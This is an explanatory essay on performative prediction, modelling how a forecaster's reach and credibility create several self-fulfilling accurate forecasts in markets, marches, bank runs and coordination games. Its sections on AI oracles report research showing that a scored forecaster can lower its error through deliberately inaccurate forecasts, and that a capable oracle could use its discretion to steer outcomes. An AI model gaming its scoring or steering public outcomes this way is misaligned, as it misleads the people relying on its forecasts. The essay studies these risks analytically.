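# How a Predictor's Reach and Credibility Widen Its Range of Self-Fulfilling Outcomes

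## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A public forecast can change the event it describes, because people act on it. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether such a forecast can ever be right. Sociologists write about self-fulfilling prophecies, and machine-learning researchers have studied the same effect since 2020 under the name performative prediction. Much of this work is about finding a forecast that will still be right after everybody has heard it. Sometimes there are several, and the number seems to depend on how many people hear the forecaster and how much they believe her.

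In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Investors trust it highly, and someone asks it about share prices. If it predicts a rise, investors buy and prices go up. If it predicts a fall, they sell and prices go down. Either answer would turn out correct, so an oracle that aims only to be correct has no reason to prefer one over the other.

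When an amateur with no followers predicts a price, nobody trades on the prediction, so it doesn't affect the price. Only one prediction could therefore be correct, and his may well be wrong.

### Reaction functions and accurate forecasts

The announced forecast, p, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents either the probability of an event or the share of people who will do something. The *reaction function* f gives the probability or share f(p) that results when the forecaster announces p. A forecast is *accurate* if it is still right after the announcement, which means that f(p) = p, or that p is a fixed point of f. The *baseline* is what would happen without an announcement. A forecaster's *range* is the set of accurate forecasts open to her, described by how many there are and how far apart they lie.

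Here f(p) is the chance that prices rise when a forecaster announces a probability p. For the amateur, f is flat. If the chance of a rise is 0.55 without his forecast, it stays 0.55 whatever he announces, so 0.55 is his only accurate forecast. For the trusted oracle, f is steep, so announcing a high p makes a rise likely and announcing a low p makes it unlikely.

A *self-fulfilling* forecast is an accurate forecast whose outcome would have been different if the forecaster had announced something else, or nothing. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is accurate but not self-fulfilling, because the sun would rise whatever anyone forecast. The amateur's 0.55 isn't self-fulfilling either, because announcing a different number would not have changed the outcome. A *self-defeating* forecast makes its own outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the machine-learning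 work, gives an everyday example of each. A recommendation model that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the clearest example of a question with more than one accurate forecast. In Heitzig's story, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much funding the startup gets. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes that number the true probability of success. Announcing 0.8 does too, "but only precariously".

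Heitzig gives only the three numbers, but a curve that fits them shows what "precariously" means. One such curve is f(p) = p − 2(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9), which equals p only at those three values. If the oracle announces 0.50, the real chance of success becomes about 0.40. If it corrects its forecast to 0.40, the chance drops to 0.28, and further corrections lead through 0.17 to 0.10, where they stop. An accurate forecast is a *stable* fixed point if repeated correction returns to it after a small error. On this curve, 0.1 and 0.9 are stable but 0.8 is not, so an oracle that starts at 0.79 and keeps correcting itself ends up at 0.1, while one that starts at 0.81 ends up at 0.9.

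### The dispute over whether public forecasts can be right

In a 1928 book, Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, lists his arguments and remarks that he contradicted himself. Morgenstern argued that samples of economic data were too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the processes behind prices followed only loose laws. Those objections would apply equally to an unpublished forecast. His other argument, which applies only to published forecasts, was that an economist's prediction, unlike an astronomer's, affects what it predicts. It changes what consumers expect, and their reactions then make it false.

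*Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) quotes the strongest version, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, where each man tries to guess what the other will do and knows the other is doing the same. He thought that adding more people made the paradox worse. His argument already depends on the forecaster's influence, because it concerns *widely accepted* forecasts, and people don't react to a forecast they haven't heard or don't believe.

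Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, the Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it is insolvent. Once enough depositors believe the rumour, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The bank is fictitious, as Biggs (2009) points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, and Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as likely strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little choice but to break strikes. The unionists then took the strikebreaking as proof that they had been right.

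Merton's definition is narrower than the one above, because he requires the belief to be false at the start. On the wider definition, a reassuring forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If depositors are already nervous, a trusted announcement that the bank is safe may stop them from withdrawing their money, which makes the bank safe. Someone the depositors trust could therefore predict either failure or safety, and the outcome would seem to confirm the prediction.

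The formal reply to Morgenstern came in two papers from 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied a market in which the published price forecast affects suppliers' expectations, and so the price. Herbert Simon studied elections in which polls draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a forecast can influence its outcome and still be right if the forecaster allows for the influence in advance.

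A traffic example shows how this answers Morgenstern. Suppose that when a traffic service announces probability p that a road will stay clear, the real probability becomes 0.9 − 0.8p. If it announces 0.9, drivers fill the road and the real probability is 0.18. If it announces 0.1, drivers stay away and the real probability is 0.82. But if it announces 0.5, the real probability is also 0.5, so the forecast is correct. Morgenstern was right that the reaction spoils most forecasts here, but wrong to conclude that it spoils all of them. Grunberg (1986) later described the result similarly in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, saying that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct public prediction exists.

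### Why the curve meets the diagonal

Simon's argument can be shown in a picture, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner redraw. The horizontal side of a square shows the forecast p from 0 to 1, and the vertical side shows the outcome f(p). On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. The reaction function f is a curve that runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve is continuous and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

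The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If it is continuous, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the corresponding result when there are several quantities to forecast at once.

The curve can cross the diagonal more than once. After the first crossing it runs below the diagonal, where outcomes fall short of forecasts. It can climb back above if the outcome rises faster than the forecast for a stretch, but then it has to come down again to reach the right edge. A curve that starts above the diagonal, ends below it and never touches it without crossing therefore crosses an odd number of times. The traffic line crosses once and the startup curve three times. The theorem guarantees at least one accurate forecast but sets no upper limit, so Heitzig locates the problem with such forecasts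 in "multiplicity" and not in whether an accurate forecast exists.

The 1954 guarantee that some forecast will be accurate requires people's reactions to vary continuously with the forecast, and they may not. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), critics such as Henshel (1995) thought continuous reactions were so socially unrealistic that the result rarely applies. A jump in people's reactions can break the guarantee. Suppose people take precautions against an accident only when its forecast probability reaches 0.5. If a forecast below 0.5 leaves the actual probability at 0.8, and a forecast of 0.5 or more cuts it to 0.2, no forecast is accurate.

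Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the jump by letting the forecaster randomise and requiring accuracy only on average. In the accident example, she could toss a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50. Her average forecast would be 0.495 and accidents would happen half the time, which is close, although neither forecast is accurate by itself. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn such forecasts however abruptly the reaction changes, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases observed. This should help a hospital that scores thousands of patients, but it's much less clear how it would help someone forecasting a single election, who has only one case.

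In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### The argument

The claim that influence widens a forecaster's range rests on five premises.

1. A forecast's influence on its outcome depends on the forecaster's *reach* (r), which is the share of the people who affect the outcome who learn of the forecast, and on her *credibility* (c), which is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person who hears the forecast gives it against her earlier expectation.
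2. A forecaster with weak influence has exactly one accurate forecast.
3. A forecaster with strong influence can have several.
4. Accuracy alone does not choose among them.
5. AI forecasters are gaining reach and credibility.

If all five are true, some AI forecasters will face questions where several answers would be accurate, and something other than accuracy will determine which one they give.

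If a forecast's reach r or credibility c is zero, then mathematically it changes nobody's expectations and has no effect on the outcome. At higher values, the size of the effect depends on how people act on their new expectations, which we can learn only by observation.

That weak influence leaves a single accurate forecast is a theorem, once "weak" means that changing the forecast by some amount always changes the outcome by less than that amount. Two accurate forecasts could not both exist in that case, because moving from one to the other would have to move the outcome by exactly the distance between them. (Continuity comes free with this definition, so Henshel's objection doesn't touch it.)

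That strong influence *can* leave several self-fulfilling forecasts is also a mathematical result, and the startup curve is enough to prove it. Whether actual markets, banks or elections have curves like that is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as bank depositors do, from "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers avoiding traffic do. In his model, expectations become self-fulfilling when all or nearly all of the group are trackers, and whether a forecaster can make a correct public prediction then depends on her credibility. A crowd of hermits gives a falling curve like the traffic line, which meets the diagonal only once, however strongly they react.

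If accuracy means f(p) = p, then all forecasts that meet this condition are equally accurate by definition. In practice, people often grade forecasters with a finer measure, such as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The expected squared error of an accurate forecast is p(1 − p), which in the startup case is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.8 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. So 0.8 scores worst, and a forecast of 0.1, under which the company will probably fail, scores the same as a forecast of 0.9, under which it will probably succeed. The expected error is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain, whether or not anybody wants that outcome. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can match outcomes perfectly on average and still have the largest expected squared error of any in the comparison. Heitzig thinks any rule for picking one value leaves discretion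 that a capable system could misuse, and would have the oracle report a set of values instead.

The premise about AI forecasters is empirical, and reach and credibility must be measured separately, because people can consult a system every day and still discount what it tells them. The forecaster's skill also matters. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her, because each degree of belief gives a different accurate forecast. This is hard to know, and he notes that a correct public prediction might exist without any forecaster ever finding it. If three different forecasts would each prove accurate once announced, a popular but mediocre system could still announce a fourth that would not. A system far better than people at modelling human reactions would be more likely to find all three.

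## How reach and credibility set the number of accurate forecasts

Heitzig wrote his startup question to have three accurate forecasts. It doesn't show how many people must hear an oracle, or how far they must believe it, before a second accurate forecast appears. Working that out requires a reaction function that includes reach and credibility, as in the model below. The model is a made-up illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to a real crowd.

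### Forecasting the turnout of a march

Suppose the people in a town are deciding whether to join a march, and each will go only if she expects enough others to go. The turnout she needs to expect is her *threshold*. The idea comes from sociology, where Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used the variation in thresholds across a group to calculate how many members would act. Let H(x) be the share of the town whose thresholds lie below x. If everyone expects a turnout of x, a share H(x) of the town joins the march.

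Before any forecast, everybody expects a turnout of b. Then a forecaster announces p, and a share r of the town hears her. Each hearer moves her expectation part of the way from b towards p and ends up at cp + (1 − c)b. The rest of the town goes on expecting b. So a share H(b) of the people who missed the forecast join the march, along with a share H(cp + (1 − c)b) of the people who heard it, and the total turnout is

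f(p) = (1 − r)·H(b) + r·H(cp + (1 − c)b).

This leaves a good deal out. Hearers have the same mix of thresholds as everyone else, nobody passes the forecast on, and c stays the same however outlandish the forecast is. (In life, people tend to discount a forecast they find implausible.)

If the forecast rises by one percentage point, each hearer's expectation rises by c points. The share of hearers who join then rises by about c·H′ points, where H′ is the slope of H at that expectation. Because hearers make up a share r of the town, turnout rises by about r·c·H′ points. If r·c times the steepest slope of H is below 1, turnout always changes by less than the forecast does. This meets the definition of weak influence, so only one forecast can be accurate.

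A function like this, which shrinks the distance between any two forecasts by at least some fixed proportion, is a *contraction*. Suppose that after each miss, the forecaster announces the turnout that resulted as her next forecast. With a steepest slope of 0.75, each new forecast is at most three quarters as far from the accurate one as the last, so her forecasts approach it wherever she starts.

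A theorem from machine learning gives a more general version for models with many parameters. Perdomo and three co-authors proved it in 2020, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates it. The theorem defines ρ (rho) as the sensitivity of the data to the model, multiplied by a factor that depends on how the model's errors are penalised. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. When the model is one number and the penalty is squared error, that factor is 1 and retraining means announcing the last outcome, so ρ is the steepest slope of f. For the march, that slope is r·c times the steepest slope of H.

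### Three forecasters, and two in between

Let b be 0.5 and let H(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))), an S-shaped curve. One person in ten then has a threshold below about 28%, and one in ten has a threshold above about 72%. Half the town has a threshold below 50%, so without a forecast half the town marches, as everyone expected. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 2.5, so several forecasts can be accurate only if rc is above 1/2.5, or 0.4.

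| Reach r | Credibility c | Steepest slope of f | Turnout she can bring about | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 49.8% to 50.2% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% to 75% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.06 | 20% to 80% | 37%, 50%, 63% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 17% to 83% | 26%, 50%, 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.03 | 6% to 94% | 7%, 50%, 93% |

The forecaster in the top row is the amateur from the introduction, who has a few followers. Whether she announces that nobody will march or that everybody will, turnout changes by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

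The forecaster in the bottom row can announce 7%, 50% or 93% and be right. The 50% forecast is unstable because a small error there roughly doubles with each correction. If she announces 51%, turnout is 52%. If she then announces 52% for the next march, turnout is 54%, and further corrections take her through 58%, 66%, 78%, 88% and 92% until they settle at 93%. If she started at 49%, corrections would take her down to 7%. Near 93% the slope is only about 0.16, so one correction shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size.

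The range widens quickly once rc passes 0.4. If reach and credibility are equal, this happens when both are about 0.63. When both are 0.65, the outer forecasts lie 26 points apart, and when both are 0.7, they lie 48 points apart. A forecaster whose audience and reputation grew slowly might therefore notice no change for a long time and then, after a fairly small further gain, find that three different forecasts would each be accurate.

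### The crowd matters too

In this town, rc above 0.4 always produces three accurate forecasts, but that's because the earlier expectation is exactly where H is steepest. The result changes if everybody expected a turnout of 1% instead. A forecaster with r = 0.9 and c = 0.5 has an rc of 0.45. If she announces 100%, her listeners expect only about 50%, and turnout is 46%. If she announces 46%, turnout is 6%. Her only accurate forecast is 0.7%, roughly what would have happened anyway. If r and c are both 0.9, she again has three, at 0.7%, 68% and 83%. Keeping r·c·H′ below 1 guarantees a single accurate forecast. When it exceeds 1, several are possible, but they exist only if her forecasts can move people's expectations to the part of the curve where thresholds are dense.

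A town whose thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 is a more extreme case. Then H(x) = x, and the formula simplifies to f(p) = rcp + (1 − rc)b. If rc is below 1, even at 0.99, the only accurate forecast is b. If rc is exactly 1, so that everyone hears the forecaster and believes her completely, then f(p) = p and every forecast from 0 to 100% is accurate.

Very small differences between crowds can matter as well. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the chain runs on until all 100 have acted. Now give the person with threshold 1 a threshold of 2. The chain stops after one person. Suppose both crowds completely trust a forecaster who announces how many will act, and each person joins if that number is at least her threshold. In the original crowd only 100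 is accurate. In the altered crowd both 1 and 100 are accurate, so one person's threshold has added a second accurate forecast 99 people away. (The count is even because the curve jumps over the diagonal between 1 and 2.)

A forecast can also lead a crowd to a result it would not have reached on its own. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling solved for every turnout at which a crowd could settle, while Granovetter followed a crowd that starts with nobody acting. The altered crowd could settle at either of two turnouts, but it reaches only the lower one if it starts from zero. A forecaster whom everybody trusted could accurately predict the higher one by announcing it.

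### Moving an outcome is different from having a choice

The forecaster with r = 0.6 and c = 0.5 can cut turnout at a march to 25% or raise it to 75%. Yet only one forecast is accurate for her: 50%, the same as for the amateur.

She can move turnout only by making an inaccurate forecast. If she announces 90%, turnout is 73%, which is 23 points higher than it would have been without her but 17 points below her forecast. If she then honestly corrects her forecast to 73%, then 65%, then 61%, her influence shrinks with each correction, and by the fourteenth her forecast is within half a point of 50%. An honest forecaster in her position has great influence over turnout but can't use it, because only one forecast is accurate. The forecaster with r = c = 0.9, by contrast, can add or subtract 43 points of turnout and still be right.

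These two powers are easy to confuse because both are present in the startup story. Evidence that a forecast moves people a great deal is evidence of the first. Evidence of the second has to show that, over some range of forecasts, people's behaviour changes by more than the forecast does. If a 20-point change in a published forecast shifted turnout by 10 points, the effect would be striking, but it would not show that the forecaster had a choice of accurate forecasts unless turnout responded much more steeply elsewhere in the range.

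A forecaster who is being graded may not give the accurate forecast, even when there is only one. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasters whose announcements affect the event they forecast. A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts in a way that rewards honesty when the forecast can't affect the event. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is some reaction function with a slope below 1 whose single accurate forecast does not earn the best score.

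A forecaster can sometimes lower her expected squared error by making an inaccurate forecast. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the real probability of an event 0.3 + 0.5p. The accurate forecast is 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If she announces 1 instead, the real probability becomes 0.8, so she is off by 0.2, but her expected squared error drops to 0.20. Making the event easier to predict lowers her expected error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, optimal forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

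In their paper's bank-run example, a newspaper's AI announces the probability of a run on a bank and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all turn out accurate. The curve's slope is 0.4 at 10%, about 1.2 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so only the 60% forecast is unstable. The slope never exceeds about 1.25, so a reaction barely stronger than one-for-one is enough to leave accurate forecasts 80 points apart.

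### How far apart accurate forecasts can lie

The slope depends on the product of credibility and reach, so which of the two is high doesn't affect the number of accurate forecasts, but it does affect how far apart those forecasts are.

Any two accurate forecasts for the march can differ by at most r, the share of the town that hears the forecast. People who miss it behave the same way whichever forecast is announced, so any difference in turnout must come from the hearers. A forecaster who reaches 30% of a town might have several accurate forecasts if the town's thresholds were bunched closely enough, but the highest and lowest would be at most 30 percentage points apart, even if her hearers believed her completely.

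Credibility sets no such limit by itself. Suppose two forecasters both have an rc of 0.45 in the town with b = 0.5. One reaches 90% of people and has a credibility of 0.5, and her accurate forecasts are about 25%, 50% and 75%. The other reaches 50% of people and has a credibility of 0.9, and her accurate forecasts are about 36%, 50% and 64%. For a given value of rc in this model, the spread is exactly proportional to reach. An assistant that almost everyone consults but only half believes therefore has a wider range than a guru with the same rc and a smaller, more devoted following.

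The limit fails if people who miss the forecast copy people who heard it. Suppose each person who missed it copies a randomly chosen hearer with probability m, and otherwise decides as before. An effective reach, r + m(1 − r), then replaces r in the formula for f. If a forecaster reaches only a tenth of the town and eight out of nine of the others copy a hearer, her effective reach is 0.9. If her credibility is also 0.9, her accurate forecasts are 7%, 50% and 93%, a range of 86 points, the same as for the forecaster in the bottom row of the table.

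So a count of users could greatly understate a forecaster's reach if others imitate those users, as they might with journalists, fund managers or the organisers of the march. It could also overstate reach, because many users may have no influence on the outcome.

Conversely, a predictor can have many accurate forecasts that hardly differ. Suppose a square has ten cafés, and people like to sit wherever the crowd is but spread themselves evenly when they have no further information. A forecaster reaches 1% of them, and her listeners all go to whichever café she predicts will be busiest. If she announces that one particular café will get 10.9% of the customers and each of the others 9.9%, she'll be right, whichever café she names. She therefore has at least ten accurate forecasts with a reach of 0.01. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule them out, because all her listeners switch cafés at once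 when the predicted leader changes, which makes the slope at a tie infinite. She can choose among ten outcomes, but no café's share differs by more than one percentage point between any two of them.

### What "many" could mean

The claim that a powerful predictor has many accurate forecasts can mean at least three different things, and how many there are depends on which one is meant.

A range of self-fulfilling outcomes can mean several levels of one quantity, such as the turnout of the march. The number of accurate forecasts is then usually small. If actual turnout follows an S-shaped curve as forecast turnout rises, there are at most three. There can be more if people's thresholds, the turnouts they must expect before they join, cluster at several levels. If a third of the town had thresholds close to 20%, a third close to 50% and a third close to 80%, a forecaster with complete reach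 and credibility would have seven accurate forecasts. Turnouts near 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% would be stable, and those near 20%, 50% and 80% would be unstable. Real groups may have clusters like these, perhaps because families or workplaces decide together, but a town with a hundred accurate forecasts for one turnout would be very unusual.

There can also be one accurate forecast for each rival option. If people want to use whichever messaging app, currency or meeting place most others will use, a trusted forecaster might name any of them and turn out right. The number of accurate forecasts then grows with the number of workable options, so with forty workable apps there may be forty accurate forecasts, and people care about the differences between them. Situations like this are coordination games, which have several equilibria with or without a forecaster. Reach still limits how far apart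 the forecasts lie, as the café example shows.

The largest numbers come from combining questions. Suppose a predictor answers n questions, each with three accurate forecasts, and the answer to one has no effect on how people respond to the others. Any combination of accurate answers is then accurate, so there are 3 to the power n of them. Ten questions give 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion. If only stable forecasts count, there are two per question, so ten questions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give about a million. A question with a single accurate forecast doesn't change the total, so a system that answers a thousand questions but strongly influences only five of them has 3 to the power 5, or 243, combinations.

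These totals can mislead, because a predictor with 3.5 billion accurate combinations still has only three possible answers to any one question, and each answer may matter only to the people it concerns. The number of questions matters because the answers could have a large joint effect if some consideration other than accuracy tipped all twenty the same way, for instance towards the outcome that is easiest to forecast. Each answer would still look like an ordinary correct forecast. The totals also rest on the strong assumption that the questions are independent. If people's reactions to one answer depend on the others, the number of accurate combinations may be smaller or larger than the product, and they are harder to find.

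### What skill adds

In this model, which forecasts are accurate depends on f, which in turn depends on who hears the forecaster, how far they believe her and what they then do. Her skill has no direct effect on f, though it may earn her more credibility over time, which would change f. Two forecasters with the same audience and the same credibility therefore have the same range of accurate forecasts, even if one is much less skilled. Skill determines whether a forecaster finds those forecasts, and on how many questions she can do so.

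A predictor can find an accurate forecast without much skill by simply correcting its errors, as long as similar events recur, but it finds only the one those corrections lead to. In the startup example, an oracle that starts anywhere below the unstable forecast of 0.8 ends up at 0.1, so it never reaches 0.9. Heitzig thinks an oracle that reports a range starting from the baseline is right to leave out equilibria on the far side of the unstable forecast, because someone who honestly started from the baseline would not arrive there.

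The town that expected a turnout of 1% has the same difficulty. For a forecaster with r and c of 0.9, a forecast of 83% would be accurate, but correcting her forecasts leads her there only if she starts above 68%. If she has only ever seen a handful of marchers, she has no data on what the town would do if it expected most people to come. To find the 83% forecast, she would have to work out how people would respond to a forecast they have never heard. A predictor with a very good model of human behaviour might manage that, and this seems to be the most important thing superhuman ability would contribute. It would also contribute coverage, since a system that can do this for thousands of questions has a long list of combinations that isn't available to a human expert who knows one or two subjects well.

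Perdomo's results suggest that finding just *one* accurate forecast takes fairly little skill. His learner starts with no knowledge of the reaction function, announces forecasts and learns from its errors. One algorithm that can do this is K29, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. Before each new case, K29 considers the possible forecasts from 0 to 1. For each candidate, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving most weight to errors on similar cases where its forecast was close to the candidate. If outcomes have tended to exceed forecasts even near 1, it announces 1, and if they have tended to fall below forecasts even near 0, it announces 0. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find a number at which the weighted errors cancel, and announces that. After n cases, the finished predictor handles each new case by randomly picking one of the n rules the learner used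 along the way.

None of this requires understanding why people react as they do. Perdomo finds that learning to make such forecasts takes about as much data and computing time as the same kind of learning does when forecasts don't affect outcomes, apart from fairly small factors. That can still be a lot of data. For the weakest test, which asks only that forecasts match outcomes on average, his 95% confidence bound on the average error is about 7.9 divided by the square root of n, the number of cases. That is 8 percentage points after 10,000 cases and under 1 point after a million. This is a worst-case bound, and a learner would often do better, but an event like a march doesn't happen often enough to supply 10,000 cases.

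If the reaction were smooth and each trial revealed it exactly, a forecaster predicting a single number would need far fewer trials. She could announce 50%, see whether turnout was higher or lower, and keep announcing the midpoint of the remaining interval. Ten comparable marches would locate an accurate forecast to within a tenth of a point. In the town with r = c = 0.9, though, the first announcement of 50% would come true, so she would stop at the unstable forecast and miss 7% and 93%. To find all three, she would have to try numbers across the whole range.

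Farina and Perdomo extend the earlier result to models that influence people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. They show that it holds for any *no-regret* learner, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. If the learner then picks at random among the models it used, the mixture is stable, so no other model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. The result needs no assumption about how people respond. In one of their examples, an event happens exactly when the forecast is at most one half. A forecaster who always announces the last outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. One who starts at 0 and then announces the average of all outcomes so far gives 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, and settles near one half. Ordinary retraining on all past data works this way, so many existing systems may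 already be moving towards forecasts that look right because of the systems' own influence.

A stable model is harder to find when it predicts many linked quantities. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of finding a single stable model, with no mixing allowed. When ρ is below 1, repeated retraining finds it quickly. When ρ is even slightly above 1, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it's as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists. This is true even for squared error and responses that are linear functions of the model. The number of trials needed can also grow exponentially with the number of quantities.

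The hardness results describe the worst case, so a real economy might well be easier. The exponential difficulty applies to forecasts that depend on each other, such as prices across a whole market. It doesn't apply to a question with a single number as its answer, such as the turnout at one march, or to unrelated questions, which a forecaster can solve one by one. A superhuman predictor could have a real advantage with interdependent forecasts, though it too would face exponential growth on the worst problems. Randomizing between forecasts avoids the difficulty, but then, as with the coin toss in the accident example, the forecasts are right only on average.

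The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that repeated retraining, the simplest method, is not guaranteed to converge when influence exceeds the limit set by the uniqueness condition. It may still converge, as it does for the march, where every starting point other than exactly 50% leads to 7% or 93%.

A plain learning algorithm with a large and trusting audience can find an accurate forecast for a recurring question without superhuman skill. If several forecasts would be accurate, the algorithm's starting point and the order in which cases came in may determine which one it reaches, and it need not represent or compare the alternatives. A system skilled enough to see all of them could work out, before announcing anything, that either 7% or 93% would come true if announced. For one-off events such as a single election or a possible bank run, nobody can correct by trial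 and error, so only a forecaster who understands in advance how people will react could reliably find even one accurate forecast.

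## Which outcomes a trusted forecast can select in a coordination game

In a *coordination game*, each person does best by doing what she expects enough others to do. If everyone in a country drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right, and vice versa. Each pattern is an *equilibrium*, meaning nobody gains by changing her own action alone. Both equilibria exist before anyone makes a forecast.

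When people choose which side of the road to drive on, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. A forecaster whom everyone hears and believes can announce either one and be right, because anyone who expects the others to drive on the left has her own reason to do so too. If everyone ignores the forecaster, she has to guess which equilibrium will occur, for instance from what people did last time.

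### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

The standard economic model of a bank run comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. A hundred people deposit $1 each, and the bank puts the $100 into projects that pay $2 per dollar if left for two periods but return only the original dollar if sold after one. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one period. Those who wait until the second period share whatever is left.

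Twenty-five depositors turn out to need their money early. If only they withdraw, the bank sells $32 of its projects, and the remaining $68 grows to $136. Each of the other 75 gets about $1.81, so they were right to wait. If everyone rushes to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying about 78 people. Anyone who had waited would get nothing, so in that case it was right to withdraw early.

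A depositor who doesn't need her money early should wait if she expects fewer than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw, and should withdraw if she expects more. So a forecaster whom everyone believes can make two accurate forecasts, 25% and 100%. Diamond points out that a forecast of 99% would be wrong, because everybody would withdraw if they all believed it.

The model has no forecaster, but we can add one with reach r and credibility c. Suppose depositors are calm and expect 25% to withdraw. The forecaster predicts that everyone who hears her will withdraw, along with the people who need their money anyway. Her hearers then expect a share of 0.25 + 0.75rc, which passes the tipping point if rc is above about 0.42. If depositors are already panicking and expect everyone to withdraw, she needs an rc above about 0.58 to stop the run with an accurate forecast. Starting the run takes a lower rc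 because the tipping point is closer to the calm outcome than to the panic. A forecaster who reaches 90% of depositors and has a credibility of 0.5 has an rc of 0.45, so she could start this run but couldn't stop it.

According to Diamond and Dybvig, the shift in expectations behind a bank run "could depend on almost anything". They also show that government deposit insurance prevents a forecaster from selecting the outcome. An insured depositor who expects a run has no reason to join it, so only the forecast of low withdrawals is accurate, however much people trust whoever announces a run. Without insurance, a trusted forecast of a run can fulfil itself among people who have already deposited, but if people learn that a run is certain before they deposit, they keep their money at home and the run never happens.

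Competing technical standards also show the effect of timing. Suppose two charging plugs, A and B, are incompatible, and the benefit of owning either one equals the share of people who own it. Before anyone has bought a plug, a trusted forecaster can accurately predict that either will take the whole market. If 40% of people already own A and won't switch, she can still accurately predict either that everyone will end up with A or that the remaining 60% will all buy B. If 55% already own A, the forecast for B fails even if everyone believes it, because a buyer who expected B to reach 45% would still prefer A.

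### A stag hunt in a large group

The *stag hunt* is a coordination game in which one equilibrium is better for everyone but riskier. Each member of a large group hunts either stag or hare. Hunting stag pays 4 times the share of the group who hunt it, so it pays 4 if everyone does and 2 if half do. Hunting hare always pays 3. Stag is therefore worth hunting only if at least 75% of the group hunt it. (Suppose that at exactly 75%, where the two pay the same, people choose stag.)

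People start out expecting a share of 0.3 to hunt stag, so without a forecast they all hunt hare. A forecaster announces that the share r who hear her will hunt stag. People who don't hear her still expect 0.3 and hunt hare. Her hearers give the forecast weight c, so they expect a share of cr + 0.3(1 − c), and the forecast comes true only if this is at least 0.75.

| Reach r | Credibility c she needs | What each stag hunter gets |
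|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Below 0.75 | No credibility is enough | Less than 3 |

In the march model, the product rc determined how steeply turnout responded to the forecast. In the stag hunt, however, a forecaster with r = 1 and c = 0.65 can bring about the better outcome, while one with r = 0.7 and c = 1 can't, although her rc is higher. The second forecaster's listeners believe her fully, but even if all of them hunted stag, they would get only 2.8 each, so hare is still the better choice. The forecast that nobody will hunt stag is accurate at every reach and credibility.

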